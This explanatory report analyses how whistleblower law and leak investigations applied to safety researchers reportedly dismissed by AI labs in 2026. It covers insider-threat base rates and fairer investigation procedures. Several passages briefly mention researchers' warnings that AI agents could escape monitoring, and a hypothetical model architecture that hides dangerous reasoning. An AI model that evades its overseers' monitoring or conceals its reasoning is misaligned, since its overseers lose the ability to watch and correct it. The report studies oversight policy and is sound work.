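- **Timing.** A punishment soon after a report suggests a connection. In 2001 the US Supreme Court said the gap must be very short if timing is the only evidence. Since 2024 section 98.6 of California's Labor Code, which overlaps with section 1102.5, has presumed retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days, though the employer can rebut this.
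- **Changing reasons.** An employer that contradicts itself looks as if it is hiding something. Adding details later is less suspicious, especially if the first statement was short.
- **Comparable staff.** The employee looks for colleagues who broke the same rule in a similar way, without having made a report, and received a lighter punishment. The employer will often reply that the cases were different.

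In Staub v. Proctor Hospital (2011), the US Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor causes a dismissal that someone else formally decides. A lab could therefore be liable if a supervisor's bias led them to name an employee as a leak suspect and this caused another manager to dismiss the employee.

All three kinds of evidence are relevant to the 2026 dismissals. In a post reprinted by The Indian Express, Korbak wrote that he had warned "for months" about losing the ability to monitor AI agents, and that he believed OpenAI fired him for those warnings. Some of them probably fell within the 90 days before his dismissal. But OpenAI also dismissed him soon after the leak investigation, so the timing fits the company's explanation too. OpenAI's differing statements about Wang's email access are the closest thing to a contradiction. A lawsuit could force the company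 to produce records of how it treated other users of Signal.

### Trade secrets and the federal immunity

An employee who reports to the government may have to reveal a trade secret to make the report credible. In 2016 Congress added section 1833(b) to title 18 of the US Code to address this. It gives people immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Someone who sues over retaliation can also give the secret to their lawyer and use it in court if they file any document containing it under seal.

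The immunity is narrower than the protection against retaliation. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, evaluators or managers at other labs. It also doesn't excuse obtaining a document unlawfully, such as by breaking into a colleague's account. It prevents liability for the disclosure but does not forbid an employer from dismissing the employee who made it.

Section 1833(b) also may not cover every disclosure that SB 53 protects. Suppose a covered employee tells the attorney general that a new architecture will let a model hide dangerous reasoning, and includes a description of the design. If no law has been broken, SB 53 may forbid the company to dismiss the employee, but the federal immunity may not apply, because there was no suspected violation to report. Employees can reduce this risk by identifying a possible breach, such as a breach of the company's own safety framework, and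 by consulting a lawyer first.

In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, proposed whistleblowing as a counterweight to trade secrecy. She argued that outsiders have trouble examining many algorithms, even harmful ones, because companies treat them as property. Her main concern was discrimination, but her argument also applies to model designs that make monitoring harder.

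### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would apply nationwide. There is no public sign that Congress had passed it by December 2026, so it gives employees no protection yet.

As introduced, the bill would protect disclosures about security lapses that could allow someone to steal advanced AI technology, violations of federal law connected with AI, and failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It does not set a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion, and it covers contractors. Workers could make protected disclosures to recipients similar to those in California, including Congress, but not to journalists or independent evaluators. Employees could complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department took too long,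 go to federal court. The bill would also prevent employers from forcing these claims into private arbitration.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. From 2 August 2026, the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. To be protected, a person must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true when they report it. They can report inside the organisation or to a public authority.

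European law, unlike SB 53, sometimes protects a disclosure to the press. The person must usually have reported to an authority first and received no adequate response within the time allowed, normally three months. They can go straight to the public if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that an authority would probably not deal with the breach, or that reporting to one would expose them to retaliation. Once they show that they made a report and suffered harm, the employer must prove it acted for other reasons.

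The directive does not cover a danger that breaches no EU law, however serious. It works through the national laws of member states, so an employee in Paris or Dublin can use it more easily than one in San Francisco. A researcher dismissed by OpenAI in California would probably have to rely on California law, even though the company sells its products in Europe.

### California's auditor laws

On 9 September 2026, while OpenAI was looking for The Information's source, California enacted two laws on AI auditors. Neither law protects a lab's employees for talking to an auditor.

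According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors who check whether companies have the internal controls needed to comply with state law must register with the state from 2029. The law forbids auditors to retaliate against their own employees for reporting that the auditor is breaking the rules. An employee at METR could benefit if METR registered and its work counted as a covered audit, but Korbak could not have. The law may help lab staff indirectly, because an audit report must describe any "material gaps" in the evidence or access the auditor received. If an auditor could record that a company had withheld information, an employee would have less reason to supply it unofficially.

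CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) contains the text of the companion law, under which the state will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The law has no whistleblower clause, and it expressly does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations. It calls for working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. Such a group might one day openly discuss the kind of agreement between competitors that Balesni wanted, but the law does not protect an engineer who reveals an employer's secrets there.

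### Four disclosures under these laws

The table shows how the laws apply to four kinds of disclosure from the OpenAI cases. These answers are tentative because no court has examined the disclosures and nobody has published the documents.

| Disclosure | State law in force | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's security memo to directors, 2023 | Section 1102.5 | Doubtful, because poor security may not have broken a law |
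| His draft to three outside researchers, 2023 | Section 1102.5 | None |
| Messages to METR or Greenblatt, 2026 | Section 1102.5 and SB 53 | None for the messages, though earlier warnings to managers may be protected |
| A tip to The Information, 2026 | Section 1102.5 and SB 53 | None |

Aschenbrenner's memo to the board probably went to protected recipients under section 1102.5, because directors oversee the company and can order changes. The memo's content may not qualify, because a company can protect its secrets badly without breaking a law. Aschenbrenner would have needed reasonable cause to think that the company had violated a specific statute or rule.

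Aschenbrenner's memo would have a better chance of protection today under SB 53. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from how a developer stores a model, and its transparency chapter requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights and to follow that description. A memo reporting that OpenAI was ignoring its published security practices would qualify much more easily, but a warning that rivals could steal its algorithms might not, because the security provision concerns weights. Aschenbrenner would also have to show that assessing or managing such risks was part of his job. The federal bill would come closest to covering what he wrote about, since it includes lapses that could let a foreign entity steal AI technology.

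None of these laws protects the draft that Aschenbrenner shared with three outside researchers, because they were neither officials nor people inside OpenAI with power over the problem. But if a court accepted his account of the earlier warning and found that the memo was protected, he would have strong evidence that the memo contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed him over the draft alone. His claim therefore depends heavily on whether the memo reported a violation of law. The usual time limit for a claim under section 1102.5 is three years, which would give him until about April 2027.

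**Messages to an outside evaluator.** METR is neither a government agency nor part of OpenAI's management. Korbak's point that talking to METR was his job may show that he followed the company's rules, but it doesn't make METR a protected recipient. Nor does the researchers' statement, reported by Engadget, that they communicated with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", though it would help to show that OpenAI had approved the contact and that its stated reason was doubtful.

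Korbak and Balesni have a better claim based on their warnings inside OpenAI. If they had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI's models might evade its control with catastrophic results, SB 53 probably protected those warnings. OpenAI might argue that a general loss of monitoring ability is not a "specific and substantial" danger. If a court rejected that argument and found that the warnings contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for using unapproved channels. Wang's claim is weaker on the public facts. Calling for slower AI development is not necessarily a report of a specific danger, and the email incident involved no disclosure unless her prompt report to the executive counts.

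Neither California law protects a tip to a journalist, even if the resulting story reveals a danger that regulators had missed. Federal labour law can protect employees who talk to reporters about their pay or working conditions, but the design of an AI model would be hard to fit into that category.

Section 1102.5 protects employees whose employer believes they made a protected report, even if they didn't. It does not protect someone wrongly suspected of talking to the press, because talking to the press would not have been protected. If OpenAI had dismissed the three because it mistakenly thought they were The Information's source, the mistake alone would not have made the dismissals unlawful.

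### Arbitration and confidential settlements

Many American employers require staff to agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator. It is not publicly known whether Korbak, Balesni and Wang signed such an agreement. If they did, they might have to bring their claims in private. California passed a law in 2019 to stop employers from making arbitration a condition of employment, but a federal appeals court blocked it in 2023. SB 53 does not mention arbitration.

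An arbitrator can order a company to hand over evidence and can find that it retaliated, but the public usually sees neither the evidence nor the reasoning. California requires arbitration companies to publish basic information about employment cases, including the employer's name and the outcome. An outsider might therefore learn that an employee won a claim against OpenAI without learning what the investigators found. Arbitration agreements do not bind government agencies, so the attorney general could still bring a public case.

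Settlements can be private, as Google's with Berland was, and so could any agreement between OpenAI and its former researchers. California restricts settlements that hide the facts of workplace harassment or discrimination, but those rules don't cover retaliation over AI safety warnings. SB 53 would protect a covered employee's freedom to speak to the attorney general, but not to the public.

From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report on these disclosures, containing only anonymous, combined information. Employees' reports are also exempt from California's public records law. These rules protect sources and trade secrets, but the public may learn how many employees complained without learning whether a particular complaint was justified.

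### Requests to inspect personal phones

Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally bars employers from requiring or asking employees to reveal social media content or to open their accounts in front of a manager. Its definition of "social media" includes text and instant messages, so it would cover Signal. An employer can't punish someone for refusing an unlawful request.

The section has an exception for investigations. An employer keeps any existing right to request personal content that it reasonably believes is relevant to alleged misconduct, but can use that content only for the investigation or a related proceeding. OpenAI had some basis for asking to see the researchers' messages with Greenblatt, since it suspected him of being part of the leak. A request to unlock a whole phone is harder to justify, because most of its contents are irrelevant. The section does not clearly state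 whether an employer can dismiss someone who refuses a lawful request, so an employee without a contract guaranteeing their job would be taking a risk by refusing.

California's constitution also protects privacy against private employers, though courts weigh it against the employer's reasons. The federal Stored Communications Act forbids unauthorised access to messages held by an online service. Consent normally makes access lawful, but only if it is genuine. In a New Jersey case, a restaurant worker gave managers her password to a private online group because she feared getting into trouble. In 2009 a jury found that the managers had broken the law. The decision isn't binding in California, and looking at messages on an unlocked phone may not count as access to an online service.

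An inspection can also reveal a protected report, such as a message to a regulator or to the employee's lawyer. If the employer then punished the employee, the inspection would be evidence that it knew about the report. Investigators can reduce this risk by looking only at messages with a named person between agreed dates.

OpenAI also had a legal reason to object to disappearing messages. A company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence, including its employees' messages. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to do this by letting employees' internal chats delete automatically during its dispute with the games company Epic. After the Hugging Face breach OpenAI could expect lawsuits, so deleted messages about the breach could have caused it trouble in court whatever they contained. But the duty is mainly the company's, and nobody has reported whether OpenAI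 told the three to preserve their Signal messages before it asked for their phones.

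## How well the warning signs separate spies from dissenters

A company usually asks to see an employee's phone after something has made that employee look suspicious, such as a friend at a rival lab or an app that deletes messages. A sign like this helps investigators only if spies show it much more often than innocent employees do. Many of the usual signs fail that test on an AI lab's safety team, where talking to outsiders and criticising the company's plans are part of the job.

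### The signs and who shows them

The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), written for US federal agencies, lists records that can help identify a dangerous insider. They include foreign contacts and travel, downloads and printing, after-hours use of privileged accounts, disciplinary files, performance reviews, outside jobs, mental health records and equal opportunity complaints. Most of these records describe ordinary life at work. The guide recommends them mainly as context for behaviour that already looks odd.

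The labs have not published lists of their own, but four signs come up repeatedly in discussions of insiders.

Investigators look at employees' outside contacts because a spy has to pass secrets to somebody. But safety researchers also talk to evaluators, academics and staff at other labs, often as part of the job, as Korbak did with METR.

Innocent people also use encrypted or disappearing messages, but nobody has published a count of how many lab employees use Signal or how many set their messages to disappear.

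**Unusual access.** An engineer who opens another project's files may be collecting them for a competitor, but safety staff often need to look at other teams' models and logs. Korbak and Balesni probably looked at records they would not normally open when they investigated the Hugging Face breach.

One warning sign is grievance. A National Insider Threat Task Force guide for organisations of all sizes gives the example of a "disgruntled employee" who left with trade secrets and sold them to a foreign company. But labs pay safety researchers to find problems, and a researcher whose warnings go unanswered is likely to become disgruntled. A spy who wants to keep their access also has a good reason to seem content.

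### An illustrative example

In this example with invented numbers, a lab has 5,000 employees, including a safety team of 200 and five spies spread evenly across the company. A warning sign, perhaps private messages to outside researchers, appears in 90% of the spies and half of the safety team, but in nobody else.

The safety team is 4% of the staff, so on average it contains 4% of the five spies, or 0.2 of a spy. The calculation for that team is:

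- **Spies flagged:** 0.2 × 90% = 0.18.
- **Innocent people flagged:** 199.8 × 50% = 99.9, or about 100.
- **Chance that a flagged person is a spy:** 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 99.9) = 0.0018, or about 1 in 556.

In the rest of the company, the sign flags an average of 4.32 spies (90% of 4.8) and no innocent people, so every flag there is correct.

The warning signs would produce about 104 flags and catch about 4.5 spies, or 1 spy for every 23 flags. About 100 of those flags would be on safety researchers, and interviewing them would turn up a spy in fewer than one in five such sweeps. A security chief who looked only at the total might think it justified all 104 interviews.

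Without the sign, the chance that a given safety researcher is a spy is 1 in 1,000, so seeing it doesn't even double the suspicion. The same sign in an accountant would be proof. Changing the assumptions affects the numbers a good deal:

| Change to the example | Chance that a flagged safety researcher is a spy | Chance that a flagged employee elsewhere is a spy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 556 | Certain |
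| The sign appears in 10% of safety researchers instead of half | 1 in 112 | Certain |
| The lab has 50 spies instead of five | 1 in 56 | Certain |
| All five spies work on the safety team | 1 in 23 | Nobody there is flagged |
| The sign also appears in 1% of innocent staff elsewhere | 1 in 556 | 1 in 12 |

Even if all five spies were on the safety team, 22 of every 23 flagged researchers would be innocent. The example assumes that no innocent employee outside the team shows the sign. If even one in a hundred did, most flags outside the team would be wrong too, as the last row shows.

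A leak investigation differs from a general search for spies because the company has evidence that somebody disclosed something. Suppose 50 people knew a secret and one of them leaked it. If ten of the 50, including the leaker, talk to outside researchers, each of those ten has a 1 in 10 chance of being the leaker, up from 1 in 50. That is a good reason to interview all ten, but nine of them did nothing wrong, and if the leaker had no outside contacts, all ten are innocent.

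### Signs that few innocent people show

A sign separates spies from dissenters much better if innocent people rarely show it, whatever their job. Suppose that 60% of spies copy files in bulk to a private account, and one innocent employee in 1,000 does. In the same lab of 5,000, this sign would flag three spies and about five innocent people. About three in eight flagged people would be spies, both on the safety team and elsewhere. The sign would miss two of the five spies, but it would flag an average of 0.2 innocent safety researchers instead of 100.

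Investigators in the Ding and Alfozan cases had evidence of this kind. Prosecutors said Ding pasted Google's confidential material into Apple's Notes app, converted it to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026) reported the Justice Department's claim that agents had found a second recorder in a bag with Alfozan's wallet and ID. The department also said that a recorder's contents were encrypted. The encryption adds little, because everyone who uses Signal has encrypted messages, while very few employees hide a recorder in a meeting room.

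Even bulk copying and hidden recorders do not prove spying. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google accused of bulk copying, was reportedly looking for evidence of discrimination. A whistleblower might also secretly record a meeting to prove what managers said. Either sign justifies investigating anyone, but investigators still have to find out what the person planned to do with the material.

Companies can also create a rare warning sign by planting a decoy, such as a fake file of passwords that no one needs for their work. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) models this method mathematically. An innocent employee may open a decoy by accident, and a careful spy may recognise it and stay away, so the model compares accusing people after one, two or three contacts. Waiting for more contacts reduces false accusations if everything else stays the same, but it also catches fewer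 spies. A company that adds decoys or watches for longer to make up for this can lose the reduction in false accusations.

The model's best threshold for acting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing a spy is much worse than making a false accusation, the best rule can be to act on the first contact. A lab that thinks a stolen model would be a disaster, and that dismissing an innocent researcher does little harm, would therefore accuse people on thin evidence. The model does not account for the harm that follows if colleagues stop raising concerns, as they may. Mehrani and colleagues studied systems such as power grids and did not test the model on real employees.

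Who opens a decoy file would also depend on what it seems to contain. One that looks like model weights would mostly attract thieves, while one that looks like a suppressed safety report would attract worried researchers.

### Research on false alarms

Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate limits how well a system can detect computer break-ins, because attacks are so rare compared with normal activity that a detector has to be almost perfect before most of its alarms are real. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites work from 2000 and 2003 which found that typically more than 90% of alarms were false, and often as many as 99%. Those figures are old and concern attacks on networks, but spies among employees are rare too.

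*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that Google has used to detect insider threats since 2018. The detector compares each file an employee opens with that person's role, team, projects and meetings, and with the people who usually open the file. It also ignores some unusual events if several people with similar colleagues did the same thing around the same time, since they probably had a shared business reason.

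Researchers tested one detector by mixing simulated attacks into records of normal activity at Google. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.01% of users a day. At a company with 100,000 employees, that is at most about ten people a day, the number of cases the researchers wanted analysts to check. They calculated that wrongly flagging 0.1% of events would produce 10,000 alerts a day at a company with 10 million daily events, and analysts would soon ignore them. Many published studies report error rates of around 1%, often using an artificial data set in which innocent employees behave more predictably than real ones.

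These results come from Google's staff and simulated attackers. Kantchelian and colleagues also accept that keeping false alarms so low means missing more real attacks. Their system was running in 2022 and 2023 while Ding copied files, yet Google did not question him until December 2023. He developed software for Google's AI data centres, so reading documents about them may have looked normal.

Comparing employees with others who do the same work would remove much of the unfairness in the invented example. A safety researcher who calls METR every week looks ordinary beside colleagues who do the same. But Google's detector examines access to documents, databases and internal websites, not conversations with outsiders. It might flag a researcher who opens another team's files to check a worrying rumour, which a conscientious whistleblower may need to do before making a report.

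### Official guidance on whistleblowers

The US government recognised early on that a search for dangerous insiders could catch whistleblowers. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) include Executive Order 13587, under which federal agencies set up their insider-threat programmes. Section 7(e) states that these programmes "shall not seek to deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. The word "detect" means that an agency may not use its programme even to find out who made a protected report.

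The 2024 guide tells agencies to consult whistleblower protection officials, train analysts to notice their own unconscious bias, and use only triggers that are "rationally related to insider threat". It also warns against using a programme to retaliate. But it includes equal opportunity complaints among the useful personnel records. Employees have a legal right to make such complaints, and an analyst who reads a file of them may come to see the person who made them as a problem.

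The Office of Special Counsel, which protects federal whistleblowers, gave a similar warning in early 2018. According to *Insider Threat Programs Could Chill Whistleblowing, Agency Warns*, by the watchdog group POGO, the office said that reporting whistleblowers to an insider-threat programme "creates a false impression that they have engaged in misconduct". POGO had complained about an Energy Department poster that said "every leak makes us weak" without distinguishing leaks from lawful reports.

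The executive order covers federal agencies that handle classified information. It does not generally bind a private AI lab, and no lab is known to have adopted a rule like section 7(e).

### Why motive is a poor test

Security experts often ask why someone disclosed a secret. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists personal grievances, "misguided ideological motivations" and spying for foreign adversaries as reasons insiders might misuse a lab's models. But managers can easily attribute ideological motives to a researcher who thinks the company is building something too dangerous.

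A sincere motive doesn't make a disclosure harmless, since competitors can read a published warning too. A thief caught with internal documents can also claim to have been collecting evidence for a regulator, and that claim would be hard to disprove if the documents were about safety.

Outsiders also misjudge motives. In July, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) described Ding, a former Google engineer, as convicted of stealing secrets "for the benefit of China". The following month, the judge acquitted him of espionage. A security team with a week and a few chat logs is less likely to get the motive right than prosecutors who had documents, witnesses and years to prepare.

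### Thirty whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, chosen at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Beri and Baker spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and press reports, and gave a range where the sources were unclear.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| First report made inside the organisation | 50% |
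| Last report made to an outside party | At least 83% |
| At least partly a moral motive | At least 87% |
| A grudge among the motives | At least 33% |
| A financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Unjustly dismissed | 20–30% |

These whistleblowers would have shown several of the usual warning signs. Most eventually contacted outsiders, and at least ten of the 30 had a grudge. Many had more than one motive, so evidence of resentment or hope of a reward would not have shown that their warnings were insincere.

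Half of the whistleblowers went outside their organization first, so an investigator can't conclude that someone who never complained to managers is a spy. Going outside first may be reasonable, since fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43% of the whistleblowers and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. Having an earlier internal report is more informative than lacking one, because a spy gains little from drawing managers' attention.

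The sample has serious limits, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. Famous cases are more likely to involve conflict, and all 30 people managed to get their information out. The sample probably omits whistleblowers whose managers quietly fixed the problem, so the true share who raise concerns internally first may be higher, and the true rate of retaliation lower. The study also has no comparison group of spies, so it can suggest how often whistleblowers have grudges but not how often spies do. Investigators need both rates to judge whether a grudge is a useful warning sign.

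The sample includes Chelsea Manning, who gave secret US military and diplomatic files to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner, who gave a secret intelligence report to a news site. Courts convicted both of crimes, but neither had any known plan to sell the material.

### What separates the AI cases

Five questions about conduct separate the AI cases better than motive does, and investigators can answer most of them from records. The table leaves out Izmailov because OpenAI has not described what he did.

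Spies and dissenters differ most clearly in who received the information and who gained from it. SFist's *Bay Area Man Arrested For Stealing AI Trade Secrets From Google* (2024) relayed a report that a Chinese firm paid Ding $14,800 a month, plus bonuses and stock options, for about his last year and a half at Google. Nobody has publicly accused Aschenbrenner or the three researchers of 2026 of making money from what they shared.

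What a person concealed matters more than whether they concealed anything. Ding hid who he was working for, while Balesni says his managers knew he was talking to Greenblatt.

Whether the person had already raised concerns internally also separates spies from dissenters well. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, describes all three as having campaigned inside OpenAI to keep its systems open to scrutiny. Whether the content was a real secret is more useful for judging the harm than for telling the two groups apart, since a dissenter can reveal a real secret and a spy can steal worthless files.

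Nine cases are far too few to prove that these questions work, and many of the answers rest on one side's account. A careful spy could also learn to raise a safety concern first and send documents to an evaluator before sending them to a competitor.

| Person | Recipient | Concealment | Gain | Earlier internal report | Real secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | His own account; he pitched to investors in China | Disguised copies, hidden companies, false badge scans | His start-up, and reportedly a salary | None reported | Yes, a jury found |
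| Li, xAI | A personal system, xAI alleges | Covered his tracks, xAI alleges | A job at OpenAI, xAI alleges | None reported | Yes, according to xAI; untested |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | None shown | Hidden recorder, prosecutors allege | Unproven | None reported | Possibly, according to prosecutors |
| Unnamed employee, OpenAI | None known; used in bets | Not public | Personal profit, according to OpenAI | None reported | Details not public |
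| Mitchell, Google | Outside accounts, according to Google; owners unknown | Not public | None alleged | Yes, about discrimination | Yes, according to Google; untested |
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Three outside researchers | Used his work account; slow to name recipients, OpenAI said | None alleged | Yes, the security memo | Disputed |
| Korbak, OpenAI | METR | Disappearing messages | None alleged | Yes, about monitoring | Not shown |
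| Balesni, OpenAI | Greenblatt | Disappearing messages, but he says managers knew of the contact | None alleged | Yes, about monitoring | He says he removed secrets |
| Wang, OpenAI | None publicly identified | She says she reported the email incident herself | None alleged | Yes, campaigned for openness | Email contents not public |

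## Procedures that limit the misuse of leak investigations

Investigators can ask an employee sensible questions and still treat them unfairly, for example if a manager whom the employee has criticised judges the answers. American employers can usually dismiss people without proving cause, so they have had little reason to guard against this. The most thoroughly tested safeguards come from workplaces where a dismissal needs a justification, such as government agencies, unionised factories and most British companies. A lab could adopt any of these safeguards without a new law.

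### Keeping criticised managers out of the inquiry

Under this rule, a manager whom the suspect has criticised may not open the investigation, choose whom to search or decide the penalty. The manager can still give evidence, and often must, because they may be the only person who knows what the employee had permission to do. Jes Staley's search at Barclays shows that good intentions are not enough, because he sincerely thought the letter criticising him was malicious.

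British regulators require large banks to make a non-executive director responsible for the independence of their whistleblowing arrangements. Anthropic used a narrower version of this rule in its 2024 safety policy. It told staff to report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, and promised to send reports about that officer to the board.

At a lab, though, an outspoken safety researcher may have criticised nearly every executive who understands the leaked technical secret. A spy could also criticise the head of security to have them removed from the investigation. A lab can limit both problems by excluding from the investigation only managers whom the suspect had criticised on record before it began. It should not hand the case to the excluded manager's deputy, who still depends on that manager for promotion. A director or an outside lawyer would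 be a better choice, with a technical adviser from another team.

### A written charge, under the rule that applied at the time

A written charge states what information the employee allegedly mishandled, when, and which rule this broke. The employee then has some days to respond before anyone decides. US federal agencies must generally give permanent civil servants 30 days' written notice of a dismissal for misconduct and at least seven days to reply. They can shorten the notice if they have good reason to suspect a serious crime. British employers follow a code from Acas, the public body that mediates workplace disputes. If an employer unreasonably ignores the code, a tribunal can increase the employee's compensation by up to 25%.

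Korbak, Balesni and Wang say they never received a written explanation, and Aschenbrenner says he had to press OpenAI to learn which document he was accused of leaking. If they had received written charges, Balesni could have produced the authorisation he says he had, and Wang could have pointed to her requests to the IT staff. OpenAI would have had to address this evidence before dismissing them.

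A company may fear that a charge would show a real spy how much it knows and give the spy time to destroy evidence. It can avoid most of that risk by copying its own records and suspending the employee's access before it issues the charge. The charge also doesn't need to name the colleague who raised the alarm.

The charge should quote the rule as it stood on the day of the alleged breach. Carroll Daugherty, an American labour arbitrator, drew up seven tests of a fair dismissal in 1966, and the first is whether the employee had warning that the conduct could lead to discipline. Arbitrators still use versions of his list in disputes under union contracts. The 2026 dismissals show why the date matters, since OpenAI was reportedly still writing its rules for METR's inquiry while Korbak was helping with it.

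An employee who finds a new way to sell a secret should still be punished, even if no rule bans that method, because the ordinary duty of confidentiality covers it. Rules with a stated start date matter more for lesser issues, such as which messaging app employees use. If managers have tolerated a banned app for years, the company can announce that it will enforce the ban from a given day and punish only use after that day.

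### Comparing the penalty with similar cases

Another of Daugherty's tests is whether the employer has treated other employees the same way. Federal agencies must also consider this under the "Douglas factors", named after a 1981 decision about a dismissed civil servant. A lab can apply the test by having someone outside the security team list the people who broke the same rule and what happened to them, before anyone chooses the penalty. Outsiders lack this evidence for OpenAI's dismissals of 2024 and 2026, and Google settled before a judge could examine such evidence in its case.

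The comparison covers only the rule-breakers a company has caught. If its security staff have inspected only a few suspects' phones, the only known Signal users will be suspects, and their treatment will look consistent. A careful employer should correct for this, and could use an anonymous survey to estimate how many other staff use Signal for work.

### Reviewing the dismissal of someone who has raised concerns

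A company can send a proposed dismissal to a committee of directors or an outside lawyer if the employee has recently raised a safety concern. The reviewer reads the charge, the employee's answer and the comparison with other cases, then decides whether the company would have dismissed someone who had never complained. An employer may have to prove much the same thing in court under California's whistleblower laws.

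The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committees of companies listed in the US to set up a confidential, anonymous way for employees to report questionable accounting. This gives directors some experience of handling complaints, but it does not require them to review dismissals.

At HP, an outside lawyer reassured a former director about the leak inquiry by repeating what the lawyers who ran it had told him. A reviewer therefore has to question the investigators directly and read their messages, and should not come from the company's regular law firm.

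A review only delays a dismissal, by perhaps a week or two, and the company can suspend the employee on full pay in the meantime. Managers might still object that staff would raise trivial concerns just to get this protection, and that nearly everyone on a safety team has raised a concern. But OpenAI is publicly known to have dismissed five researchers in disputed leak cases in two and a half years, so it would not have needed many reviews.

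### Limiting the inspection of personal phones

If a company limits an inspection to one contact, one app and agreed dates, an independent examiner can copy the relevant messages and leave the rest of the phone unread. American courts sometimes appoint such examiners in trade secret lawsuits, when one side wants the other's devices searched and neither trusts the other to do it.

A spy can defeat a narrow search by saving a contact under a false name or using a different app, and a spy who expects inspections can also prepare for a broad search, for example by keeping a second phone. The broad search mostly exposes more private information about people who didn't prepare. If the company has strong evidence of theft, it can go to the police, who can ask a judge for a warrant.

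### Publishing totals

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many employees its security staff questioned in September 2026. A yearly report could give the number of leak investigations, people questioned and people dismissed, and how many of those questioned and dismissed had earlier raised a concern. Siemens, a German engineering company that had been through a huge bribery scandal, publishes yearly figures on compliance cases and the dismissals that followed.

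Suppose a lab questioned 30 people about a leak, ten of whom had raised safety concerns, and dismissed three people, all from those ten. If the lab had picked the three at random, the chance of this would be about 3% (10/30 × 9/29 × 8/28). Such a low chance would not prove retaliation, because the ten might also have had more contact with outsiders, but it would give directors and journalists a reason to ask for the comparison with similar cases.

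When a company reports how many leak investigations it has run, small totals can identify people, which the company can avoid by combining several years. A company can also lower its count by calling a leak investigation something else, so somebody independent of the security staff needs to check how they classify cases.

### What the labs' own policies promise

Employees who trust an internal channel have less reason to leak. The table lists the main terms of three labs' channels, taken from what each lab first published or from its parent company's rules.

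| Lab and policy | Who receives a report | Anonymous reports | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, policy on raising concerns (October 2024) | Managers, HR, legal and compliance staff, or a hotline | Yes, by hotline | Banned |
| Anthropic, safety policy (October 2024) | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the board if the report concerns that officer | Yes | Promises a policy against it |
| Google DeepMind, under Google's code of conduct | Managers, HR, ethics and compliance staff, or a helpline | Yes, by helpline | Banned |

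Anthropic's terms cover only breaches of its safety policy, while the other two cover most kinds of misconduct. Anthropic's arrangement is more likely to get a report about a dangerous model to someone who understands it, and the others are more likely to do so for a report about harassment or fraud. Anthropic also promised in the same policy that its exit agreements would not stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. California's SB 53 has since required every large developer to offer an anonymous channel, so the labs now differ less on that point.

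A ban on retaliation does little for someone accused of leaking, because the company will say it is punishing the leak. Of the safeguards described above, the written charge and the comparison with similar cases would help such a person most.

Outside ratings of these policies are limited. The Future of Life Institute graded seven AI companies in a July 2025 safety index, and its *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) contains OpenAI's answers to the survey for that index. The institute found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. OpenAI published the policy after the scandal over its exit agreements, and two years later it was in the most public dispute of any lab over the treatment of safety staff.

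*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a broader assessment, scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The assessment looked for independent checks on management, though it did not set out to grade whistleblowing channels. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. The scores reflect what companies had written down, which may be more or less than they do.

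### New rules for staff who talk to outside evaluators

On 15 October 2026, two weeks after OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, Anthropic announced that METR's staff had begun work inside the company. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, since some details would help malicious actors or competitors. It would rather show those details to evaluators, who can then publish their conclusions.

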